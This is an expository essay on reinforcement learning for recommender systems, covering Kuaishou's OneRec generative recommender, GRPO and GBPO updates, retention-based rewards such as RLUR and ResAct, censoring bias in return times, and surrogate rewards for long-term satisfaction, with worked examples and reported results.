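Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for a network to have a separate output for each. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company gives every video a semantic ID, a code of three tokens. One model turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into lists of numbers, and is trained to make these lists similar for videos that appeal to the same people. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into, for example, 8,192 groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first token. The algorithm subtracts the group's centre from each video's numbers and clusters what remains to get the second token, then repeats this for the third.

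Videos with similar content tend to share their first tokens, so what the model learns about one video carries over to others, including new ones. With 8,192 values per token, there are about 550 billion possible codes, so most don't belong to any video.

The probability of recommending a video is the product of the probabilities of its three tokens:

π(video | user) = P(s₁ | user) × P(s₂ | user, s₁) × P(s₃ | user, s₁, s₂).

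To find the most likely videos, the system runs a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial codes after each token and extends only those. OneRec generates 512 videos per request this way. It can also generate a whole list at once, as *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes, so the model can take the other items into account without SlateQ's explicit choice model.

Training starts with supervised learning. OneRec takes a summary of up to 100,000 videos from the user's history and learns to predict the code of a video the user later saw. The version with 0.9 billion parameters needed about 100 billion such examples. Since the old pipeline chose those videos, this stage mostly teaches the model to imitate it, so the OneRec team added reinforcement learning to outperform it.

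### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from work on language models that solve problems with checkable answers. For one user, a training step starts by generating a group of G candidates with a recent copy of the model, π_old. A reward function scores each candidate, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

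Here is an invented group of four.

| Candidate | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.18 |

The update then raises the probability of A and lowers those of C and D. It does so by maximising the group's average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where ρ is the importance weight π/π_old and the clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At first ρ is 1, and the update is the same as in REINFORCE with the advantage in place of the return. With ε = 0.2, the push on candidate A stops once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents one group from changing the model too much.

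GRPO needs no critic because the other candidates serve as the baseline. But it also has no next state or discount factor, and its only sequence is the three tokens of one video's code, so the horizon depends entirely on what the reward function measures.

### OneRec's rewards and results

OneRec's main reward is the P-Score. A network computes it for each user and video by predicting responses such as clicks, long views and likes, then combining the predictions into one number. Engineers still choose how much each response counts when they train this network. For a random 1% of users, the system generates 512 videos, scores them with this network and uses the scores to make a GRPO update. The team modified GRPO so that the importance weight of a candidate with a negative advantage can't go far above 1 + ε.

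Reinforcement learning pushed many candidates down, which also made valid codes harder to tell from invalid ones. Fewer than half of the generated codes then matched a real video. An additional reward for valid codes raised the share to 95%. Another reward adjustment lowered the P-Score of clips from viral content farms when they took up too much of the feed. This cut their exposure by 9.6%, while viewing time remained stable.

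The team tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou's main app and Kuaishou Lite. One group of users saw the model's own top videos, while the other saw videos that the reward model picked from those OneRec generated.

| Change from the old pipeline | OneRec alone | With selection by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
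| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% |

The generator alone only matched the old pipeline, though at about a tenth of the operating cost. Nearly all of the gain came from a second model that ranked the generator's output. In a separate comparison, training with the P-Score reward increased time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite relative to OneRec without it. Kuaishou then expanded OneRec to about 25% of requests.

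When the team simplified the reward to just the predicted chance that the user would view the video, watch time was 5.2% above the old pipeline's, compared with 4.6% without reinforcement learning, but the number of videos viewed was down 15%, compared with 13%. In another test, sampling candidates from the current model instead of the pre-trained one raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but actual time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributed the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise the predicted reward without a matching improvement for users.

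### Learning from real responses

For the next version, the team therefore added a reward based on what users did. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), a video's score is the percentile of its playing time among videos of similar length that the same user has watched, so long videos don't score higher just because they are long. The top quarter of videos in a batch get an advantage of +1, videos that the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

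Using playing time as the reward avoids the errors of a reward model, but playing time is also a proxy. In live tests on the main app, the new reward raised time in the app about as much as the reward model did (0.30% versus 0.27%), but it raised comments by only 0.9%, compared with 15.5% for the reward model. With the new reward and an architecture that cut computation by 94%, OneRec-V2 increased app time over the first version by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite.

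Because OneRec-V2 learned from videos that people had seen, it again needed π_old, the probability that the behaviour policy would show each video. This was known for videos that OneRec had generated but not for those from the old pipeline. For the latter, OneRec-V2 set π_old equal to the current model's probability, which makes the importance weight 1 and leaves the old pipeline's selection bias uncorrected. YouTube's 2019 generator instead estimated the missing probabilities with a second softmax.

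The team found that disliked videos could destabilise training even with a weight of 1. The model might already give such a video a tiny probability, and the update would keep pushing that probability down hard. They introduced gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO) to fix this.

### Three instabilities and a bounded update

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), some of them at Kuaishou, compared how hard GBPO and other methods push on the score of a single token in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. Let p be the token's current probability and q its probability under π_old. For a token with a negative advantage, GRPO's push is proportional to (p/q) × (1 − p), or zero once p/q is below 1 − ε. GBPO replaces q with the larger of q and 1 − p. The table gives the push per unit of advantage for sample values, with ε = 0.2.

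| Old probability q | Current probability p | Push under GRPO | Push under GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The second row shows the case that caused problems in OneRec-V2, where GRPO pushes hard on a token that the model already almost never picks. In the third row, a token that has become ten times likelier gets a push about ten times as strong, with no upper limit, so a few bad candidates can dominate training. In the last row, the clip discards the candidate, so it has no effect on training. Under GBPO, the push is never larger than p and never exactly zero. For tokens with a positive advantage, it is at most 1 − p, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident.

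Zheng and colleagues tested this offline on Amazon product reviews and on reviews from the games shop Steam. A frozen ranking model scored 32 candidates for each user, and the top five got a reward of 1. On Steam, they trained each method three times, and all five rival methods collapsed in every run, while GBPO never did. A run counted as collapsed if the share of users whose next item was in the top ten fell by more than two percentage points from its best level.

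The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. On Steam, the hit rate in the top ten was 7.6% before reinforcement learning and 9.0% with GBPO, while rival methods reached 8.7% to 9.1% before they collapsed. In a single-run comparison on the Amazon data, GBPO was best on six of twelve measures. Distillation, which trains the generator to copy the ranking model's scores without reinforcement learning, was best on the other six and did not collapse either. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the information in the ranking model's scores, and that reinforcement learning is only one way to transfer it to the generator.

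### A better top ten and a worse top 500

Since OneRec did best when another model chose from its 512 videos, the quality of the whole candidate list matters, not just the quality of the first few. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, measured both on five sets of Amazon reviews. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on users' logged next items, then applied GRPO with groups of 16. The logged item earned a reward of 1, and the other candidates got larger penalties the higher the model had ranked them. Groups without the logged item earned no reward and had no effect on training.

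The table shows the percentage of cases in which the logged item was among the model's top 10 or top 500. The last column gives results for the remedy described below.

| Dataset (items) | Top 10, before | Top 10, GRPO | Top 500, before | Top 500, GRPO | Top 500, GRPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (3,459) | 16.0 | 16.4 | 52.8 | 47.7 | 52.1 |
| Industrial (3,686) | 13.2 | 13.7 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 53.6 |
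| Beauty (12,101) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Toys (11,924) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 35.6 |
| Sports (18,357) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The loss is large only on Office. On Toys it is 0.6 points at 200 and nearly disappears at 500. But on every dataset, between 14% and 22% of the logged items that had been in the top 500 dropped out, while others moved in.

The cause is that GRPO treats every candidate except the logged one as wrong. In mathematics a sampled answer that doesn't match the solution is wrong, but a shopper who bought blue ink might just as well have bought black. With a plain reward of 1 for the logged item and 0 for the other 15, the logged item's advantage is about +3.87 and each of the others gets about −0.26. An item's score therefore rises overall only if it is the logged item in more than one in 16 of the groups that affect its score. The score of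 a product that one in 30 of these shoppers would buy next falls, even though the product may belong in their top 500. Because the network generalises, the product's score also falls for similar users, and products that the model rarely samples move above it.

To check this explanation, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the negative advantages. This eliminated the loss in the top 500, but also the gain at the top. When they kept only the negative advantages, the top-500 hit rate fell by 19 to 21 points. They also used the model from before reinforcement learning to predict which items would be penalised most. On Office, the hit rate fell by 27 points for users whose next purchase was one of the most penalised items.

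The proposed remedy, out-of-rollout anchoring, keeps the GRPO update unchanged and adds a penalty for changing the relative scores of 16 items outside the group. These items are chosen because they share their first tokens with a candidate, which makes them the most likely to be harmed. The penalty recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on Office and brought results on the other datasets slightly above their starting level, with no significant loss in the quality of the top ten.

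These catalogues are far smaller than Kuaishou's, and no live ranker chose from the lists. However, industrial data shows a sign of the same problem. *GenRec* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, reports that GRPO lowered the top-50 hit rate from 71.9% to 69.8% unless the developers added a gate to the reward. OneRec may be less exposed because its reward model scores every candidate, so a good video that the user never saw can still get a positive advantage.

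Other researchers have tried to make the logged item an easier target. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives partial credit to candidates whose code begins with the same tokens. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) uses hints for groups that never reach the logged item. In the five datasets above, between 58% and 89% of groups missed it at the start of reinforcement learning.

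### How far these rewards look

The reward definitions settle whether any of this training is long-term.

| System | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Predicted responses to the video, a valid code, and less credit for excess viral content |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Playing time of the video, with a penalty for a dislike |
| Zheng and colleagues | A place in the ranking model's top five of 32 |
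| Chen, Yang and colleagues | A match with the logged next item |
| *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* | A full or partial match with the logged next item, and a reward based on rank |

None of the five systems rewards anything that happens after the current request, so they are all contextual bandits, whatever algorithm trains them. OneRec can use a history of 100,000 videos, but its reward covers only the response to the next one. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking model as the reward for Kuaishou's shopping recommendations, so its reward extends only as far into the future as the ranker's predictions.

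Retention can still improve. In the first OneRec test, Kuaishou's measure of user activity over seven days rose by 0.05% on the main app and 0.08% on Kuaishou Lite. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version for Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, with separate decoders for watch time, shares and new videos. In a seven-day test, it raised time in the app by 0.37% and the number of users who came back on day seven by 0.19% compared with ordinary OneRec. The experiments measured these gains, but an immediate reward does not train a model to produce them.

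Adding later rewards to GRPO would mean predicting what users would have done after options they never saw, as with Hong and colleagues' ranking weights. Matveev and colleagues trained a sequence model of users' feedback on music. Their system can use it to score several possible continuations of a session by their predicted discounted rewards, then recommend the first track of the best one. OneRec-V2's second reward would be easier to extend because it uses only videos that people were shown, and the log records whether those people came back.

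## Rewarding a user's return

Apps record when each person opens them, so designers can reward a recommender for users' returns instead of for clicks or playing time. In one of the best-documented attempts, Cai and colleagues built RLUR ("reinforcement learning for user retention") to shorten the time between users' visits to Kuaishou. Its live test ran for more than 100 days.

### What counts as a return

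Next-day retention measures whether a person opened the app on the following day. Seven-day retention measures whether they opened it on the seventh day or, in some definitions, on any of the next seven days. Designers can also measure the time until a person returns or count the sessions in a fixed period. These measures can give conflicting results.

| Next visits | Back on Tuesday | Back between Tuesday and next Monday | Return time | Sessions in the next seven days |
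|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday at 10 p.m., then none for two weeks | No | No | 2 hours | 1 |
| Every evening at 8 p.m. | Yes | Yes | 24 hours | 7 |
| Saturday at 8 p.m. only | No | Yes | 5 days | 1 |

A user can return quickly after one session and then almost stop using the app. A reward based only on the next gap between sessions would favour the recommendations that led to this pattern, so RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention) adds up the gaps after many future sessions. Platforms care about return times mainly because they determine the number of daily active users. A return doesn't necessarily show that the user benefited.

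### Why returns are hard to learn from

A recommender gets some response to every item it shows but only one return per session. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *ResAct*, collected a log of 99,899 users of a short-video platform, with 25.9 million requests but only 6.1 million sessions. On average, the system therefore has to evaluate about four recommendations from a single return.

Each recommendation also has little influence on whether the user returns. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, call this a low signal-to-noise ratio. As an invented example, suppose 60% of users come back the next day and a better set of videos raises this to 60.1%. For the measured difference to be twice its standard error, a platform would need about two million sessions with each set.

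Return times also vary with users' habits and with factors outside the app, such as weekends and public events. In the log from Xue and colleagues, a quarter of users had an average return time below 4.3 hours and another quarter above 11.3 hours, so a return after eight hours is slow for some users and fast for others.

### How RLUR passes credit back

Each time a Kuaishou user requests videos, RLUR sets the eight weights in the ranking formula, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics of past feedback, the videos and responses from the last three requests, and information about the candidate videos.

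The goal is to minimise

T₁ + 0.95 T₂ + 0.95² T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the return time after the current session, T₂ the return time after the next one, and so on. A critic, Q_T, learns to estimate this sum. Its training target depends on where a request falls in the session:

- Last request: T + 0.95 × Q_T(first request of the next session)
- Any other request: Q_T(next request in the same session)

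Suppose a user returns after 10 hours and the critic's estimate for the first request of the next session is 200 hours. The target for the last request of the current session is then 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200 hours. The target for the request before it is the critic's estimate for the last request, and so on back to the start of the session.

RLUR therefore assigns the full 10 hours to each request instead of dividing them among the requests. Differences between requests appear only because the critic averages over many sessions. If sessions of this kind usually lead to 200 hours, but to 206 once the user has skipped all six videos in the second request, the critic will associate the extra 6 hours with those skips. The actor can then learn to avoid weights that often lead to them. The six videos share one set of weights, so RLUR never estimates the effect of a single video on the return.

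### Immediate rewards as a guide

Learning from such rare rewards is inefficient, so Cai and colleagues added a second critic for immediate rewards. One part of the immediate reward is the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. They justify this by the correlation between immediate feedback and users coming back.

The other part is a bonus for unfamiliar situations, which encourages exploration. The system measures unfamiliarity by training one network to copy the output of another network whose random parameters never change. The copy is least accurate for user histories that the system has rarely seen, and the size of the error is the bonus.

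The actor minimises the first critic's estimate minus the second's, with equal weights. This trains RLUR to increase watch time and bring people back sooner. The separate critics keep the frequent immediate rewards from interfering with the estimate of return time.

### Correcting for habit

To reduce noise, Cai and colleagues compare each return time with a prediction for that session. A classifier estimates P, the probability that the user will return sooner than T₆₀, the time within which 60% of returns happen. Since a share 1 − P of returns take at least T₆₀, the average return time must be at least (1 − P) × T₆₀. They use this lower bound as the predicted return time, and the critic learns from the ratio

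T / ((1 − P) × T₆₀),

capped at 3. Here is an invented example with T₆₀ = 12 hours.

| User | P | Predicted return time | Actual return time | Ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the app many times a day | 0.9 | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.0 |
| Opens it about once a day | 0.2 | 9.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.5 |

The frequent user came back in half the time, but that return counts as the worse result. However, the cap discards a lot of information. The frequent user's ratio reaches the cap of 3 after 3.6 hours, so a return after four hours counts the same as one after four weeks.

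Frequent users could still dominate training, and their habits differ from those of other users. Cai and colleagues therefore trained one policy for highly active users and another for less active ones.

The delay also means that the policy has often changed by the time a return arrives, so the new policy is learning from an old one's choices. Cai and colleagues multiply the actor's loss by (p/p_b)^1.5 whenever p > p_b, where p is the current policy's probability density for the logged weights and p_b is the density under the policy that chose them. They say this gives less weight to samples on which the two policies differ more, but the formula as printed gives those samples a larger multiplier.

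### What RLUR achieved

Cai and colleagues first compared the methods in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public dataset of short-video logs. The simulator predicts a user's feedback, whether they leave, and on which of the next ten days they return.

| Method | Average return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, an automated search for good weights | 2.036 | 58.7% |
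| TD3 (actor-critic) | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| RLUR with only the return-time critic, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| RLUR with only the return-time critic, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Nearly half of the full method's improvement over the cross-entropy method came from the additions to the basic return-time critic. Cai and colleagues did not test the additions one by one, so we can't tell from the table whether the immediate rewards, the correction for habit or something else helped most.

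In the live test on Kuaishou, the control used the cross-entropy method. TD3 was left out because its training was unstable. After 100 days, the tested method showed gains over the control.

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Frequency of opening the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

The platform considers a change of 0.01% in retention or 0.1% in daily active users statistically significant. The frequency of opening the app rose over eight times as much as next-day retention, which suggests that many of the extra visits came from people who would have returned the next day anyway. We would expect this from a reward that favors a two-hour gap between visits over a four-hour gap.

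The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, and Cai and colleagues don't explain the jump. RLUR as a whole worked better in the test than the search it replaced, but it's unclear how much the return-time reward contributed, because RLUR also optimised immediate feedback and adapted the weights to each user's state.

### Earlier designs that combined clicks and returns

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Returning is Believing*, modelled clicks and returns together using a bandit. It scores each item by the chance of a click now, the clicks expected from future visits, and how much the system would learn by showing it. A return needs no separate reward because its value comes from the extra chances to click. Wu and colleagues proved that their method loses clicks, relative to the best possible policy, at a rate that falls over time, while a method that ignores return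 behaviour keeps losing them at a steady rate. They tested the method in simulations and on a log from Yahoo's front page.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, put both signals into one Q-network for a shopping feed. Their system, FeedRec, chooses items directly instead of setting ranking weights. Its reward for each item is

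clicks + 0.005 × items viewed + 0.005 × β / (time until the next visit),

where β is a constant whose value they don't give.

FeedRec's network learns by bootstrapping, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per item. The average session in its log had about 13 items. If the return reward arrives with the last item, the first is credited with only 0.9¹², or 28%, of it. RLUR avoids this loss by not discounting within a session. FeedRec also keeps separate summaries of a user's clicks, skips and purchases, because skips are so common that they would otherwise obscure the other two. It learns partly from simulated users to make training more stable.

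Zou and colleagues trained four versions with different rewards on 15 days of logs and estimated their performance from the next two days, using capped importance weights.

| Reward | Clicks per session | Items viewed per session | Return time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 6.96 |
| Items viewed | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.88 |
| Return time | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.93 |
| All three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.90 |

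Zou and colleagues, who ran no live test, estimated that rewarding returns alone produced more clicks than rewarding clicks alone. This is strong support for the longer horizon only if the estimates are reliable, and there is reason to doubt the return times. The same procedure gave one of the conventional recommenders a return time of 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the log was 17 days, so the figures can't be ordinary averages of observed gaps.

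### Comparing people with their own past

The reward 1/(return time) favours people who already use the app often. Measured in hours, cutting a frequent user's gap from two hours to one raises it by 0.5, while cutting another person's gap from a week to a day raises it by less than 0.04. Xue and colleagues wanted to turn occasional users into frequent ones, so ResAct compares each gap with the person's own average:

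reward = min(user's average return time, 11.3 hours) / actual return time,

rounded down to a whole number and capped at 5. Someone who usually comes back after six hours earns the system 3 points by returning after two hours, 1 point by returning after four, and nothing by returning after seven.

The limit of 11.3 hours is the 75th percentile of users' average time away, and it partly undermines the aim of rewarding people for returning sooner than usual. A person who usually stays away for three days but comes back after one earns no reward, because 11.3/24 rounds down to 0. The quarter of users who return least often earn a reward only if they come back within 11.3 hours.

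ResAct assigns the reward for a user's return to the end of the session, and a critic passes it back to earlier requests, discounted by γ = 0.9 per request. The policy stays close to past behaviour, as in the Tencent system that kept ranking weights near logged ones. It generates 20 actions like those in the log, adjusts each slightly, and uses the one with the highest critic score.

When Xue and colleagues rewarded return time, the average reward estimated from logged data was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best competing method. When they added 20 random actions for the critic to choose from, the result fell to 0.55, which shows how easily a critic overrates actions it has rarely seen. They didn't test the method live.

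### Treating a session as a flow

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, used the kind of network that can also build slates step by step. Here the finished object is a whole session, and each recommendation is one step. The network learns to produce sessions with probabilities proportional to their reward, which is

(1 / return time) × exp(α × sum of immediate rewards),

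with α setting the importance of immediate feedback.

To share the credit, a second network estimates a "flow" F for each state. The flow at the end of the session should equal 1/(return time). Before that, each step from state s to state s′ should satisfy

F(s) × P(s′ | s) = exp(αr) × F(s′) × B(s | s′),

where P is the policy's probability of moving to s′, r is the immediate reward, and B is the estimated probability that s was the state before s′. Training reduces the difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

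Suppose the session will end after one of two recommendations. The user would return after one day following the first and after four days following the second, and B is 1 for both. With no immediate rewards, the end states have flows of 1 and 0.25, so the flow before the choice is 1.25. The policy then picks the first recommendation 80% of the time. If the second also brings an immediate reward of 1 and α is 1, its share rises from 20% to about 40%, because e × 0.25 is 0.68. (The numbers are invented.)

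The return reward reaches the first recommendation without discounting, as in RLUR. However, the calculation stops at the user's next return, while RLUR's extends about 20 sessions ahead.

In a simulator based on KuaiRand, the average return time was 1.50 days with the flow network, 1.79 with RLUR, 1.89 with the cross-entropy method and 2.38 with TD3. In the simulator that Cai and colleagues built from KuaiRand, TD3 had done slightly better than the cross-entropy method. So the ranking of methods depends on details of the simulation or the training.

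Removing the immediate rewards from the flow network lengthened the return time by 4.7% and cut the click rate by 45%, so immediate feedback helped even when the goal was to bring people back. Giving it more weight did not always help, since return times were also longer with α at 1.5 than at 1.

Liu and colleagues then used the method to set ranking weights at two stages of a commercial video platform. The control in the first stage used fixed weights, and the control in the second already used reinforcement learning.

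| Change from the control | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day retention, all users | +0.015% | +0.002% (not significant) |
| Next-day retention, less active users | +0.069% | +0.056% |
| Watch time | +0.558% | +0.224% |

The method beat RLUR by 16% in the simulator. On the live platform, where the control already used reinforcement learning, it did not measurably change overall retention, but less active users came back more often.

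### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems avoid rewarding returns directly. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* uses playing time instead because every video produces this signal and it correlates closely with users' activity over seven days. Wang and colleagues similarly rewarded later actions within the session at Pinterest.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* still trains on returns, but it labels revisits to saved pins, which, unlike general visits to the app, are each linked to an item.

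*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses the relationship between a viewer and a content creator as the unit of long-term value. Its developers first used the method to increase revenue from live streams on Kwai. In a test on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, with 20% of users in the treatment group, the method raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The developers consider even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant on a platform of this size.

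### People who have not come back yet

When a user is still away after five days, their return time is known only to be longer than five days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, has methods for handling it.

Grob, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model*, applied these methods to visits to a shopping website. They warn that leaving out people who haven't returned makes the average return time too short. Counting those people's time away so far as their return time still makes the average too short, because they haven't come back yet.

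The bias can also make the worse of two recommenders look better. In a hypothetical example, 100 people see feed X, 100 see feed Y, and the platform observes them for seven days.

| | Feed X | Feed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Return after 1 day | 60 people | 60 people |
| Return after 5 days | 0 | 30 people |
| Return after 20 days (not yet observed) | 40 people | 10 people |
| Average return time without the people still away | 1.0 days | 2.3 days |
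| Average with 7 days for each of them | 3.4 days | 2.8 days |
| Estimate from a survival model | 5.7 days | 3.1 days |
| True average | 8.6 days | 4.1 days |

Y brings back 90 people within the week and X only 60, but to a system that learns only from completed gaps, X looks more than twice as good. Y looks worse because 30 of the people it brought back took five days, while under X those people did not return within the week and so are missing from the data. A recommender trained this way would learn to drive away people who are slow to return.

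The survival model in the table assumes that everyone returns at the same constant rate λ. A person who returned after t days contributes the probability density λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a person still away after t days contributes e^(−λt), the probability of staying away at least that long. The likelihood is highest when λ is the number of returns divided by the total time everyone has been away. For X, 60 returns over a total of 340 days away give an average return time of 340/60, or about 5.7 days. This estimate is still too low because the people who stay away from X clearly differ from those who return after a day, so the constant-rate assumption is wrong.

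Grob and colleagues used the same kind of likelihood but used a recurrent neural network to predict the rate from a person's history. Their model was better at separating people who would return from those who wouldn't than either a survival model or a recurrent network alone.

Using 1/(return time) as the reward can also reduce the bias. A person who is still away after seven days can contribute at most 1/7, so counting that person as 0 causes only a small error. In the example, X would then score 0.60 and Y 0.66, which is the right order. Leaving these people out would give X 1.00 and Y 0.73, which is the wrong order. Next-day retention avoids censoring once the next day is over, but it treats X and Y as equal.

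In a recommender that trains continuously, the most recent data are the most biased. At noon on Tuesday, the return time for Monday evening's sessions is known only for users who have already come back. A new policy can therefore look better than the old one because its users have had less time to stay away. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error in experiments. A change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but still produce less total value than the old system, because some users left for good.

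The designs above only partly address this. Xue and colleagues reported no overall average return time for their log, because the return times of people who appeared once may be infinite. In RLUR, a session gets its reward when the user opens the app again, and Cai and colleagues mention no correction for users who never do. The cap on the ratio could provide a correction. For the frequent user in the earlier example, the capped ratio is certain to be 3 once 3.6 hours have passed without a return, so the system could record that value then.

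## Predicted stand-ins for long-term satisfaction

A recommender does not have to wait for a user's return before it learns. It can predict the return from what the user does in the first hours or days and take that prediction as the reward at once:

r = f(early signals).

Designers fit a function f to predict a later outcome, such as how often each person visited five months on, from signals such as clicks, viewing time or saves. They fit it to old logs that contain both the signals and the outcome. Statisticians call signals that stand in for a later outcome surrogates. Medical researchers have long relied on them, for example when they judge a cancer treatment by tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

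A prediction can also be less noisy than the outcome itself, because it leaves out much of what happens to people for unrelated reasons. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Californian job-training programme. It used data from the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than when using the nine-year outcomes themselves.

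### When a stand-in is valid

The main condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989, is that the early signals carry the action's whole effect on the later outcome. Once you know the signals and the user's characteristics, knowing which item the system showed must not improve your prediction. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) writes this for recommenders as

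q(x, a, s) = q(x, s),

where q is the expected long-term reward, x describes the user, a is the recommendation and s stands for the early signals. Athey and colleagues add a condition they call comparability: the signals must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old data and in the new situation.

In an invented example, a platform wants people to return the next week and compares its old feed with a clickbait feed.

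| What the user does | Old feed | Clickbait feed | Chance of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watches to the end | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Clicks and leaves within seconds | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Does not click | 80% | 70% | 50% |

With the old feed, 54% of users return, compared with 49% with the clickbait feed. Suppose the designers fit f to the old feed's log, using clicks as the only signal. In that log, 70% of the people who clicked returned, as did 50% of those who didn't click. So f predicts a return rate of 54% for the old feed and 56% for the clickbait feed. A recommender with f as its reward would switch to the clickbait feed because the predicted return rate is two points higher, even though the actual rate is five points lower.

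If f also includes whether the user watched to the end, it correctly predicts 49% for the clickbait feed. But the thumbnails might also annoy people who never click, lowering the true return rate to 47%. Because none of the signals records this annoyance, f would still predict 49%. Athey and colleagues use a similar case of clickbait advertising to argue for combining several surrogates, which usually reduces the error but may not eliminate it.

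The condition can also fail when the recommendation affects the outcome only through the signals. People may watch more and return more often in weeks when they have free time. A model fitted to their logs will predict more returns when people watch more, but a recommender that gets a busy person to watch longer does not give them more free time, so the predicted returns may not follow.

Designers often can't detect either failure. The old logs contain signals and outcomes, and a short experiment contains actions and signals. Athey and colleagues show that no such pair of datasets can contradict the assumptions. Testing them requires data that includes actions, signals and outcomes together, which usually means running a long experiment. After an industry workshop, *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) concluded that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even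 if a platform can run only a few.

An imperfect surrogate can still be useful for choosing between two finished systems. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied models that predict a long-term outcome from early values of the same measure. It concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit to Netflix of running more tests with short experiments outweighs the greater reliability of long ones. A surrogate used as a reward needs to be better, because training moves the system towards whatever raises its prediction, including behaviour that was rare in the old logs.

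### Google's search for surrogates

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for surrogates in the logs of two million people who seldom visited a large Google content platform. Only 2.3% became frequent visitors within 20 weeks. In a longer log, the change took 15 weeks on average, so it is too slow and too rare to serve as a reward.

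They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a frequent visitor from people's behaviour in the first four weeks. The inputs included the variety of topics a person consumed, how much of each item they finished, how often they repeated items, and how soon they came back to each page of the site. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher about 69% of the time. Among people who had consumed similar amounts at the start, the figure was 57% to 63%, so part of the model's accuracy came from identifying people who were already more active.

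Wang, Sharma and colleagues did not use the forest's prediction as the reward. They took the two inputs that mattered most consistently, the variety of topics and the time between homepage visits, and built each into a REINFORCE recommender by hand. For variety, the formula is

R = original reward × exp(5 × change in entropy),

where the entropy covers the topics of the past two weeks and the change is the one that the new item causes. Suppose someone watched eight cooking videos and two football videos in that period. A first travel video multiplies the reward by about 3.7, and another cooking video multiplies it by 0.88. For a person with 80 cooking videos and 20 football videos, the travel video multiplies it by only 1.3. The bonus is therefore largest for light users, whom the designers most wanted to reach.

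For homepage visits, the reward is 11 times as large if the user comes back to the homepage within a set time and properly watches or reads something there. This is close to rewarding returns directly, but with a shorter wait and only for items the user consumed.

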